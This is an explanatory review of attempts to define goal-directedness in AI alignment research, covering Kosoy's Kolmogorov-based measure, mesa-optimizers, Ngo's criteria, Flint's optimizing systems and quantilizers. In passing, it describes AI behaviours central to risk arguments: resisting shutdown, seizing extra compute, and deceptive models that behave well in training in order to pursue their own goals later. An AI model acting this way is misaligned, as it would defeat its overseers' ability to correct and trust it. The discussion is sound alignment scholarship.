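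These results depend on the experimenters having picked four sensible goals, which did not include running in circles. If the method considers every possible program instead, any agent can be turned into a device by writing the planning procedure into the device's description. This adds only a fixed number of bits, so however long the observer watches, agents can never beat devices by more than that amount. The paper suggests also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But agents' planning time is not penalized, so now everything may look like an agent, and the paper suggests offsetting this with a heavier penalty on long utility functions, for example 2^(−2ℓ) for a function of length ℓ. The answer in a close case will depend on such choices, which the paper accepts because it regards agency as relative to an observer.

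### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but argues that Shah missed a connection. Modelling a system as a maximiser is only sometimes a good idea, and on this view a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility.

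Fernandez separates two senses of "efficient". The first concerns effort. Somebody with a chess program's source code could work out its next move on paper, but it is usually much quicker to ask what one would do in its place to win. The second concerns compression. A Python program could predict Shah's twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, consider everything the robot might do, and pick whatever scores highest on a contrived utility function that gives 1 to the actual results of its twitching, but it would be longer and predict no better. The utility function is also useless in advance, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do.

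This definition restores a link between coherence and danger. If the best way to predict a system is to imagine having its goal, we should usually expect it to do what a person with that goal would do, such as getting more computing power and avoiding being switched off. Shah replied that the definition would also apply to laptops, since some people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something. A reply in the same thread gave the example of mice, which a good definition should count as agents without implying that they are dangerous. The danger would then depend on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, not just on whether it describes one.

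Fernandez concedes that the effort sense depends on who is predicting. The compression sense depends only on the choice of programming language, and changing the language changes the answer by at most a constant. That constant matters little for complicated systems, but it can be thousands of bits, which is more than it takes to describe a twitching robot or a thermostat completely. For such simple systems, the choice of language could determine whether they count as goal-directed.

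Another commenter had a more practical complaint. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, one has to work out its behaviour and compare it with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do that can probably check directly whether the AI will deceive people, without a definition of goal-directedness.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Fernandez's idea of compression has a standard mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a robot either twitches or keeps still at each of 1,000 steps, and we record this as 1,000 ones and zeros. If it always twitches, a program of perhaps 60 bits can print the record. If it decides by coin toss at each step, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than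 990 bits but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, so fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

Vanessa Kosoy used this measure to ask whether one could tell from behaviour alone that a policy is goal-directed, an idea that came out of a correspondence with Adam Shimi. Simply requiring the policy to have much higher Kolmogorov complexity than its goal fails, because the policy can be described as "the best policy for this goal in this world", which is hardly longer than a description of the goal and the world. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so it leaves out the work of finding the best policy. Kosoy therefore began with a measure that also counts time and memory, both when the policy runs and when something like training produces it. Kosoy later realised that the definition also makes sense without counting them, because the default prior it uses is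 not computable.

In that version, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some prior ζ and some utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E(π′) ≥ E(π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + *g*

Here E(π) is the expected utility of π, and a prior is a set of beliefs about how the world will respond to each action. The default is ζ₀, the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable world and more to simpler ones. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is a penalty in bits for using ζ instead of the default, and K(U) is the penalty for the utility function. In words, describing any policy that does at least as well as π takes at least *g* more bits than stating the goal.

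Suppose the prior takes 100 bits to describe and the utility function takes 200, so the goal takes 300 in total. Policy A achieves an expected utility of 0.8, and the shortest policy that achieves at least 0.8 takes 1,000 bits. A's intelligence for this goal is 1,000 − 300 = 700. Policy B takes 5,000 bits but achieves only 0.5, and the shortest policy that does at least as well takes 350 bits. B's intelligence for this goal is only 350 − 300 = 50, because the measure doesn't count needless complexity.

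A contrived utility function that gives 1 to whatever B does would not raise B's score. The function has to describe B, so it takes about 5,000 bits to specify, and B itself is a 5,000-bit policy that does as well as B. This leaves *g* at about zero. When a commenter objected that a small wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function, Kosoy answered that this was why the definition excludes such functions. To score highly, a policy needs a utility function much simpler than itself.

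The penalty on priors has a similar purpose. A policy might look optimal given the belief that any departure from it leads to disaster, but complete certainty of this would carry a penalty of infinitely many bits. It is less clear that the penalty rules out near-certainty, since a prior that keeps a thousandth of its weight on ζ₀ is penalized by at most about 10 bits.

Kosoy gave a short proof that, for a fixed goal, higher intelligence means higher expected utility. Suppose π₁ and π₂ have intelligence *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the same goal, with *g*₁ > *g*₂, and let C be the price of the goal.

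1. Every policy that does at least as well as π₁ takes at least *g*₁ + C bits, by the definition of *g*₁.
2. Since π₂'s intelligence is below *g*₁, π₂ fails the same requirement. So some policy π does at least as well as π₂ and takes fewer than *g*₁ + C bits.
3. By step 1, a policy that short cannot do as well as π₁, so E(π) < E(π₁).
4. Therefore E(π₂) ≤ E(π) < E(π₁).

In the example, π is the 350-bit tidy policy. It matches B but is too short to match A. The proof doesn't compare policies with different goals, and a policy's overall score comes from whichever goal suits it best.

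If no computable policy can do as well as π, then π has infinite intelligence and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed. No actual computer could run such a policy. Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a well-defined prior and utility function, which would count against Stuart Armstrong's argument that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Kosoy soon said that the formal version of the conjecture was probably false but that another version might work.

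### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens when training produces a program that pursues a goal of its own. They defined an optimizer by its structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. The paper was not a reply to Shah, although Shah commented on drafts.

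A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and picked this one. Similarly, training optimizes a neural network that classifies images, but the network generally doesn't optimize anything itself. A network could be an optimizer, though, if training happened to produce one that makes plans and compares them. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

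The training process selects a network by its performance in training, so the mesa-objective may differ from what the programmers wanted. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

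Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the one that a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. They note that even a brick arguably has one, by the same construction that Shah used, so they look inside the system. Shah, however, had already denied that search was necessary or sufficient for goal-directedness. Hubinger and colleagues more or less grant this in a footnote. They are worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

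### Ngo's six criteria

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) responds directly to Shah. Ngo broadly agrees with Shah but thinks the issue is more complicated. He considers defining coherence by preferences over states of the world or by preferences over whole sequences of states. Under either definition, the mathematical results imply little about real behaviour unless we restrict the preferences to things that humans consider relevant. For example, we call Omohundro's traveller incoherent because we assume that nobody values driving in circles. Ngo concluded that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which at least makes it clear that human judgement is involved. He later lost confidence in the two definitions but still stood by the general argument.

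The next year Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, tried to describe goal-directedness more fully. Ngo finds utility functions too broad to be useful for predicting what a powerful AI will do. Dennett's stance requires knowing beforehand what goals a system is likely to have, and people know this for animals and chess programs but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Neither approach deals well with systems that pursue a goal but choose badly. Ngo thinks the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is promising, but asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents, and objects that it puts simple step-by-step optimisation procedures in the same class as human planners.

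Ngo's alternative is a list of six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-awareness.** The system understands that it belongs to the world and that what it does has effects there.
- **Planning.** It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism.** It chooses between them by how good their results would be.
- **Scale.** Effects that are distant in space or time can change its choice.
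- **Coherence.** All its parts work together on the plan it has judged best.
- **Flexibility.** It changes its plans when circumstances change, and doesn't simply repeat old patterns of behaviour.

A calculator probably meets none of Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. A system that answers questions could lack planning or consequentialism and still be very useful. Ngo doesn't present the list as precise or complete. To count as goal-directed, a system needs to score highly on most of the criteria, but not all.

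Scale matters most for the argument about AI risk. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone does. Ngo suggested in the comments that cost needn't be the reason, because the goal "get a coffee" comes with a lot of context and people don't extend it to strange ways of making coffee slightly more certain. An AI trained to solve maths problems might similarly never consider seizing more computers to solve them. A reader replied that an AI that does seize the computers has the same goal and more agency. Ngo thought that scale is a property of both the goal and how the agent thinks about it.

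On this account, goals are made of whatever concepts the system has. They need not concern states of the world, so "keep my promises" can be a goal. The system's goals extend to new situations as its concepts do. This avoids the problem Shah raised with utility functions, but nobody knew how to find the concepts inside a large neural network. One commenter also doubted that Ngo had avoided the problem of explicit representation, since a system that compares plans by their results must somehow represent the value of those results. Ngo agreed that the criteria depend on the system representing the value of its choices, and was unsure how much of an improvement this was.

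Ngo also separates being goal-directed from being dangerous. An AI could score highly on all six criteria but have the goal of remaining subordinate to humans, and so might never try to gain influence. Shah had wanted the concept to exclude approval-directed agents, but many of them would count as goal-directed under Ngo's criteria, and their safety would depend on what their goals were.

### Flint's optimizing systems

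Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) compares a program that solves an equation with a team of people building a house. Both can recover from interference. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. If somebody overwrites the program's current guess at the square root of two, its next steps correct the error and it reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were changed like this.

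Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved. When a house is being built, for example, the builders, the bricks and the half-finished house all belong to it. The definition doesn't require identifying which part does the optimizing. A tree, for instance, grows towards its full size even if someone cuts off a branch, although no one part of the tree directs its growth.

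A bottle cap fails Flint's test because the water just stays where it is, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A satellite also fails, because it stays in any new orbit it is pushed into. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes only weakly, because it recovers from a push but not from meeting a barrier. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system deal with barriers, but also makes it fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could break it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint calls how easily a system can be redirected like this its retargetability, and suggests that this may point towards a concept similar to agency.

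This behavioural definition draws little on Shah's posts, but it fits Shah's intuition that what matters is how a system copes with changed circumstances. Shah thought it significantly better than any earlier attempt to ground the idea of optimisation. It also handles vacuity without measuring complexity, because a system must reach the target from many starting points and after many disturbances, not just in one history.

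Flint was defining optimization, however, and treated goal-directed agents as a smaller class of optimizing systems. A robot that moves a ball to a destination belongs to the smaller class, but a tree doesn't. The essay gives no exact rule for deciding which optimizing systems are goal-directed agents.

### What the definitions make of a thermostat

Orseau and colleagues discuss the earlier example of a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 65 degrees, and Flint briefly mentions a heat regulator. The other verdicts follow from applying each definition to the thermostat.

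| Definition | Is the thermostat goal-directed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | "Heat when cold" and "keep the room near 65" are about equally simple |
| Fernandez | Depends on the observer | The goal is the easier model for somebody who has never seen the switch, but the rule for the switch is at least as short |
| Kosoy | Hardly at all | The policy is so short that it leaves no room for a simpler goal |
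| Hubinger and colleagues | Not an optimizer | It never searches |
| Ngo | Hardly at all | It is close to zero on all six criteria |
| Flint | An optimizing system, together with the room and heater | The temperature returns to about 65 after somebody opens a window |

Kosoy's verdict follows from the definition. A policy always does as well as itself, so its intelligence can't exceed its length in bits minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal. If the thermostat's rule takes 100 bits, its intelligence is below 100 for any goal, no matter how reliably it heats the room.

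How we classify thermostats doesn't matter for safety, but the behavioural and structural definitions also disagree about a powerful system, AlphaGo's policy network. This network suggests moves directly from the position, and it plays well even without the program's tree search. Orseau and colleagues regard it as strongly inviting the intentional stance, since "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a huge list of numerical weights. By the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, it is probably not an optimizer, unless its weights implement a search learned in training. The verdicts differ because the definitions do, and neither comes from a mistake about how the network works.

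### The exploratory posts of Shimi and Campolo

Shimi and Michele Campolo tried out their own ideas in a series of short posts in 2020. *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*, which LessWrong lists under Shimi's name, takes a side in this disagreement. If its title is right, the chess program and the table of its moves are equally goal-directed.

Shimi's *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals* separates having a goal from being able to achieve it. A beginner who loses every game of chess may be trying to win as hard as a grandmaster. The toy experiments of Orseau and colleagues allow for this, since a system could take nearly twice as many steps as necessary and still be classified as an agent. The distinction fits less well with Kosoy's definition, which for a fixed goal never gives the player with the lower expected utility a higher score. The beginner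 may be doing well according to a different prior, but then one has to look for that prior.

Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* compares two ways to specify a policy for getting out of a maze. One is to list a direction for every square in a table. If the directions follow no pattern, the table needs two bits per square, or 20,000 bits for a maze of 100 by 100 squares and 2 million for one of 1,000 by 1,000. The other is to give a learning algorithm a map and a simple reward, 1 for the exit and a small penalty everywhere else. The description of this procedure stays the same length however large the maze gets. In Campolo's view, people who say that an agent's goal is to leave mazes are giving a short description of what it does in many different places.

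Campolo knew that a reward function can also be written to fit any policy, but such a function would be about as long as the table, so it would not shorten the description. Shah objected that a short description is not sufficient, because an agent that always takes action A has an extremely short description and no goal. Campolo agreed, and pointed out that this agent does nothing to ensure it can keep taking action A if something goes wrong. Someone replying to Campolo suggested excluding the agent because its only goal concerns its own output, an idea related to another of Shimi's posts, *Locality of goals*. Campolo thought this distinction was useful.

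Another commenter asked how the measure would apply to a chess program like AlphaZero, which learns by playing itself. In the commenter's rough figures, code that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the code that trains the player takes 50,000, and the trained network takes a billion. The Kolmogorov complexity would be 50,000 bytes, because it ignores the year that the training code must run before it can play. The commenter had been thinking of the billion-byte network, which actually chooses the moves.

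The post also gives a reason to worry about short descriptions. If a few lines stating the goal determine the whole policy, an error in those lines can make the policy arbitrarily different from what its designers wanted. Campolo suggested designing agents that use some compression but have explicit rules for unusual situations, which would put them between a table and an agent with a clear goal.

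## The literature review of January 2021: five tests and four proposals

The short posts of 2020 explored one idea at a time. In January 2021 Shimi and Campolo, joined by Joe Collman, published *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, which compares other people's ideas. They looked for recurring intuitions in earlier work, turned each into a test for definitions of goal-directedness, and applied the tests to four proposals.

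Shimi had explained the purpose two months earlier, in the sequence's first post. Shimi thought a clearer concept of goal-directedness would help every approach to alignment Shimi knew of. One is attainable utility preservation, which aims to limit an AI's impact on the world by requiring that each action leave the AI able to do at least as well as before on a wide range of possible goals. The method represents those goals as reward functions, which raise the vacuity problem, so a better idea of what a goal looks like could help researchers choose which functions to include. A clearer concept could also help people who worry about learned optimizers check whether their arguments still hold for a trained system that pursues a goal without storing an explicit objective.

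The authors treated intuitions much as a scientist treats measurements, an idea they credited to Kosoy. A definition should match intuition in simple, obvious cases, and one that contradicts a basic intuition needs solid support from most of the other intuitions. The authors didn't necessarily share these intuitions. They assumed that goal-directedness has different levels, but not that the levels form a single scale, since some might not be comparable.

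Most of the review's sources came from alignment researchers. It also used Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, a survey of the neuroscience of habits and goals, and work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what reward somebody is after by watching them act. Ngo, Kosoy, Shah and Hubinger commented on drafts, so several of the people whose ideas the review assessed could object before publication.

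### Restricted goals

The first test requires the set of possible goals to include only some utility functions, or to consist of something other than utility functions. This requirement is a response to the vacuity problem. The authors found nobody who defends allowing all utility functions, but people disagree about what should replace that set.

Fernandez's answer to Shah keeps utility functions but implicitly favours simple ones. In *When do utility functions constrain?*, a forum user called Hoagy suggested another restriction, which is to pick a class of utility functions where the agent's available actions systematically change its expected utility under every function in the class. A stone with a utility function that assigns 1 to every possible history has the maximum from the start and can't lose it, so calling it a maximiser tells us nothing. A chess player who values winning, by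 contrast, can raise or lower the expected result with every move.

Hoagy's condition excludes the stone, but it doesn't obviously exclude the function that gives Shah's robot a utility of 1 for each twitch. The robot would lose utility by keeping still, so its actions make a difference. Excluding that function requires first choosing a class of functions that leaves it out, and how to choose the class was the original problem.

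Ngo's alternative is to build goals from the system's own concepts. The authors pointed to some evidence that goals of roughly this kind can be useful. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote goals as logical conditions in a language designed for planning problems. Their program inferred goals from behaviour better than a standard Bayesian method did, and its guesses resembled those of people who saw the same behaviour.

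The authors also considered restricting goals to states of the world, which would exclude Shah's agent that picks actions starting with "A". They suspected the matter was subtler, because Shah had also refused to count twitching as a goal. Their test therefore doesn't specify which utility functions count as goals, and a definition that allowed all but one would pass if the test were read literally.

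### Explainability

A definition of goal-directedness should come with a way to explain what systems do in terms of goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more predictive power this explanation should have compared with a purely mechanistic one. The authors count both efficiency and precision as predictive power.

This test comes mainly from Dennett. The review also cites a similar idea in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour "more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". When a footballer scores the winning goal, the ball's path is easiest to explain by Newton's laws, but the player's behaviour is easiest to explain by her wanting her team to score. The review treats the grid experiments of Orseau and colleagues as partial support.

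Efficiency and precision can conflict. Knowing that AlphaGo is trying to win lets a spectator predict the result with little computation, but not the next move. Somebody with the program's code and weights could in principle predict every move, though this would take enormous computation, and no explanation based on goals could be more precise. The test therefore makes sense only if we compare the goal with mechanistic explanations that an observer has enough computing power to use. But then a system might become less goal-directed because the observer got a faster computer, which is also a difficulty in Dennett's account.

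Commenting on a draft, Shah called this a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but doubted that we could learn much about AI risk from the resulting definition. Shah had also argued that an observer who knows more about an AI than just its goal will usually predict its behavior better. So the test covers a disagreement about whether the best explanation of a dangerous system would mention goals.

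### Generalization

Generalization should increase with goal-directedness, if it is suitably defined to capture how behaviour adapts to changes in the environment. The authors found no rebuttal to this, at least for systems with some competence. Shah's test is about predicting behaviour in new circumstances, and flexibility is one of Ngo's six criteria. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned optimizers to generalize well, though possibly in pursuit of the wrong goal.

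Psychologists had been working on a similar distinction for much longer. In the first half of the twentieth century, many of them thought that a rat learning a maze was building up links between stimuli and responses, while Edward Tolman thought it was learning a map. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes how the argument developed. In one classic experiment, rats explored a maze that contained no reward. When experimenters later added one, these rats learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze. They had evidently learned the layout without being rewarded for any particular turn.

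Later researchers moved from mazes to levers and set two criteria for goal-directed action: the animal must know what the action leads to, and it must want that result at the time. To test whether it wants the result, experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food and then make the food unpalatable. They then return the lever but deliver no food, so the animal can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to unpalatable food. A goal-directed animal presses less, while an animal acting from habit keeps pressing. To test whether the animal knows what the lever does, experimenters can make food equally available with and without a press and see whether it stops pressing.

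Dolan and Dayan connect these two kinds of behaviour to two methods in reinforcement learning. A model-based system uses an internal model of the world to work out where each sequence of actions would lead. A model-free system relies on stored estimates of how well each action has worked in the past. To illustrate the difference, they describe a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the goal. A boulder may block only the short path, or both the short and medium paths. After running into the boulder and returning to the start, the model-based system can use its map to work out whether the medium path is still open. The model-free system has recorded only that the short path failed, so it tries the medium path either way.

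Planning takes a lot of computation, because with two options at every step there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 steps. Stored estimates take little computation to use but go out of date when the world changes. People seem to combine the two methods. In an experiment by Daw and colleagues, each first choice usually led to one particular second stage but occasionally to another. People then made a second choice, which could earn a reward. Suppose a first choice leads to the unusual stage and the person wins. A model-free learner, which relies on stored estimates, will tend to repeat that first choice because a reward followed it, whereas a planner will tend to switch because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the stage where the person won. A mixture of the two methods fitted people's choices best, and people varied widely in how much they relied on each.

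This literature supports the idea that goal-directed behaviour adapts to changes and comes in degrees. But it defines the two kinds of control by what goes on inside the animal and tells them apart by changes in behaviour, so it doesn't fit fully on either side of the forum debate. Dolan and Dayan also warn that "model-based", "declarative" and "goal-directed" are almost certainly not fully commensurable, even within their own field.

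The behavioural test has proved hard to apply to people. One experiment that Dolan and Dayan cite found that people with little training responded less for a food after eating their fill of it, while those with extensive training kept responding. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that three later studies failed to replicate this. They suspected that some participants who seemed to be acting from habit still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, so they ran a version in which participants lost money if they responded for the devalued outcome. Among 107 students, those who trained for three days showed no more habitual behaviour than those who trained for one, and most participants adjusted their responses after the devaluation. Habit-like responses were more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including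 some who had misunderstood the instructions.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports a similar result from three preregistered experiments. When pressing a key began to reduce the chance of a reward, people with three days of training cut back on pressing as much as people with less training. Training does seem to strengthen habits that other tests detect. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, extra training made people slower to change a practised response under time pressure.

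Someone who keeps pressing the key for a snack may be acting from habit, or may be collecting snacks for tomorrow. An observer who guesses the wrong goal will think the collector is acting from habit. The same problem came up with Shah's tic-tac-toe table, which fails to adapt or plays perfectly depending on the goal we ascribe to it. So we can't tell how well a system generalizes until we have decided what its goal is, and the test for restricted goals helps little with that.

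### Far-sightedness

The fourth test requires more goal-directed systems to have longer-term goals. The authors found a clear split between fields on this test. Dennett's account and the neuroscience both allow for long-term goals but give them no special importance. A rat that presses a lever to get food a second later can be fully goal-directed.

Alignment researchers, however, seemed to agree that looking far ahead was fundamental to goal-directedness. Ngo's criterion of scale requires sensitivity to distant effects. Shah's list of designs without goals includes agents that care only about their supervisor's short-term preferences. Eric Drexler distinguishes Comprehensive AI Services from goal-directed systems partly because each service has only enough resources to consider short-term consequences.

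The authors thought this intuition probably came from the dangers that alignment researchers study. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist being switched off only if it cares about games it could play later. A deceptive system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards, which also requires it to look ahead. The authors cautioned that the intuition needn't apply to goal-directedness outside alignment. This caution is sensible, but it means the test describes goal-directed systems that people have reason to fear, and a definition could fail it while still capturing the ordinary meaning of "goal-directed".

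The wording also doesn't distinguish the timescale of a goal from that of a plan. Someone who saves for retirement by automatic monthly payment has a goal decades away but does almost no planning, while a chess player may think fifteen moves ahead in a game that ends the same day. Ngo's criterion concerns the effects that influence a choice, whereas the test concerns goals. The difference would matter to an overseer who hopes to detect deception by looking for long-term planning.

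### Competence, and the case of quantilizers

The last test distinguishes two kinds of competence. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can achieve its goal across many contexts. A definition of goal-directedness should require only a minimal amount of it. Efficiency is how fast the system moves towards its goal, and this should increase with goal-directedness.

In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win, possibly against a range of opponents. Efficiency concerns things like how many moves a player takes to win. Suppose one player can beat 90 of 100 opponents and another can beat only 20. Against the 20 that both can beat, the stronger player averages 70 moves to win and the weaker player averages 30. The stronger player has more ideal accomplishment, but the weaker player is more efficient and therefore more goal-directed by this test.

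That verdict seems right if the stronger player is dawdling, but wrong if they prefer a slow, safe win, since a slow win achieves the goal of winning as fully as a quick one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts winning a tennis match with winning it within a certain margin or time limit. If we treat these as different goals, much of what looks like efficiency at one goal is success at a stricter one.

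The review gives another version for systems that earn utility as they go along. This version uses regret, which is the utility a system misses out on compared with the best it could have done. Ideal accomplishment then concerns how little regret is possible for the system, and efficiency concerns how much regret it actually has.

They had good support for asking for only minimal ideal accomplishment. On Dennett's approach, good and bad chess players differ in their beliefs about the game, but both are trying to win. A structural definition doesn't need even a minimum, because an observer can find even a hopeless system's goal by looking inside it. Inverse reinforcement learning also offers some evidence, because programs can sometimes infer people's goals from quite poor attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey, for example, avoid reading too much into someone's mistakes by assuming that the person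 could only have chosen paths close to the one they took.

The claim about efficiency comes mainly from the assumption of rationality in Dennett and Fernandez. A rational system moves towards its goal as efficiently as possible *given its beliefs*. A driver who takes a long detour because of a wrong map is acting rationally but gets there slowly. Measured by travel time, the driver is inefficient and so less goal-directed, even though the route is perfectly efficient according to the map. The authors acknowledge the role of beliefs when they discuss Dennett, but leave it out of the test.

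They also report a possible counterexample, Jessica Taylor's quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer is less extreme. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one, then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their probability in the base distribution.

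Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trading plans, and the most profitable one crashes the market. A maximiser is certain to choose it. Someone picking from the base distribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance is 1 in 100. With *q* = 0.01 it picks from the best 10, and the chance rises to 1 in 10.

A general bound follows from the way a quantilizer chooses. It never takes an action with more than 1/*q* times the action's base probability. If γ(*a*) is that base probability, Q(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking the action, and *c*(*a*) is a cost that is never negative, then

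Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and relying on this bound doesn't require knowing what the costs are. MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and works badly in repeated games. In the trading example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that made 100 independent choices would have about a 63% chance of picking the disastrous plan at least once.

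Shimi, Campolo and Collman describe quantilizers as an attempt to reduce efficiency while keeping ideal accomplishment. They suggest that if a quantilizer can still achieve its goal in many cases, efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of goal-directed systems than with goal-directedness itself. But a defender of the test could reply that a quantilizer is safer precisely because it is less goal-directed than a maximiser. Refuting that would require showing that the two are equally goal-directed, which takes a definition. The authors kept the test as it was, so the literature's apparent agreement on efficiency is weaker than its wording suggests.

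### Optimization and agency

Goal-directedness would not need its own definition if it were just another name for optimization or agency. The authors looked for a simple relation between these concepts, such as one containing another, but did not find one.

The review considers two meanings of optimization. One is internal search, as in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where a system searches through possibilities for one that scores well. Writers who define goal-directedness by its structure usually assume that goal-directed systems search, and some add further conditions. Ngo, for example, also requires self-awareness. On this view, goal-directed systems are a subset of searching systems. But Dennett counts a thermostat as an intentional system, and a thermostat doesn't search, so the subset claim holds only if one excludes the behavioural half of the literature. The reverse claim, that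 all searching systems are goal-directed, also fails because it ignores the structural writers' extra conditions.

In the other meaning, which is Flint's, an optimizing system reliably moves towards a small set of target configurations. Flint counts goal-directed agents as a subset of these systems. The authors objected that an optimizing system has to succeed, whereas a goal-directed one need not. A beginner who tries to win at chess and always loses doesn't push the game towards a win. Not all optimizing systems are goal-directed either, since a growing tree hardly meets all five tests. This second point depends on the tests being right, but Flint had also excluded trees from the goal-directed agents.

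Agency was no easier to define. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, writing about agency across several sciences, require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively regulate its interaction with them, and do so according to a norm by which it can succeed or fail. By this definition, a simple proto-organism that maintains itself can be an agent, but a person's involuntary tremor isn't an act of agency, because it can't succeed or fail at anything. The norm must also come from the system itself, so a program that optimizes a function supplied by its designers is not a model of agency. That would rule out many systems that alignment researchers call agents. Russell and Norvig, in a standard AI textbook, use the word much more loosely and treat only some agents as having goals. Ngo treats agency and goal-directedness as the same thing.

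The authors concluded that the two concepts overlap considerably and that goal-directedness looked more tractable. They also noted that a group can be more goal-directed than any of its members, which a definition based on a single agent could easily miss.

### How the four proposals scored

The review then assessed four proposals against its five tests: Dennett's intentional stance, Fernandez's version of it based on utility maximisation, Ngo's six criteria and Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence. It gave reasons for its assessments but did not score the proposals. For Fernandez's version, it discussed only the test about goals and cited experiments by Orseau and colleagues as evidence that the approach could work.

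| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-maximisation version | Ngo's criteria | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Weak: relies on the everyday idea of a desire | Met: the goal must explain behaviour more simply than the mechanism does, though "simply" remains undefined | Promising but hard to judge: goals consist of the system's own concepts | Goals are pairs of a utility function and a prior; no clear verdict |
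| Explainability | Strong: it is the point of the definition | Not scored separately | Met: planning and weighing outcomes allow both mechanistic and goal-based prediction | Partly met at infinite *g*, not secured at finite *g* |
| Generalization | Strong: accurate beliefs let the system adapt | Not scored separately | Met, assuming competence: the system adapts its plans | Met for a fixed goal: adapting means gaining more expected utility |
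| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Not scored separately | Met: the criterion of scale requires it | Not addressed |
| Competence | Met: needs minimal ability, and efficient systems fit the stance better | Not scored separately | Met: no minimum ability, and efficiency should follow from several criteria | Met: for a fixed goal, higher *g* means higher expected utility |

The judgement of Kosoy's measure on restricted goals seems too cautious. The measure penalises long utility functions, which directly addresses the vacuity problem, but the authors don't mention this penalty under this test.

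Their complaint about explainability is sound, because a policy's goal may not predict its actions under Kosoy's definition. At finite *g*, the policy can fall well short of the best possible result, and knowing the goal doesn't tell us where it will go wrong. They objected instead that Kosoy's definition sets only a lower limit on the length of a policy's description, whereas they expected a policy that is easy to explain by its goal to have a short one. A policy with an intelligence of 700 bits for a 300-bit goal must take at least 1,000 bits to describe, and could take a million. But a long description isn't the problem, since a goal could save an observer the most effort when the goal is short and the policy is long.

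### How far the tests decided the verdict

The authors named the utility-maximisation version and Kosoy's measure as the two particularly promising proposals. The table gives little support for that choice. Ngo's criteria meet four of the five tests, and the remaining one is hard to judge. Kosoy's measure doesn't address far-sightedness, and it provides explainability only in a limiting case that no real computer can reach. The authors didn't apply most of the tests to the utility-maximisation version. It presumably inherits the intentional stance's strengths in explanation and generalization, but then it should also inherit the stance's lack of any claim about the long term.

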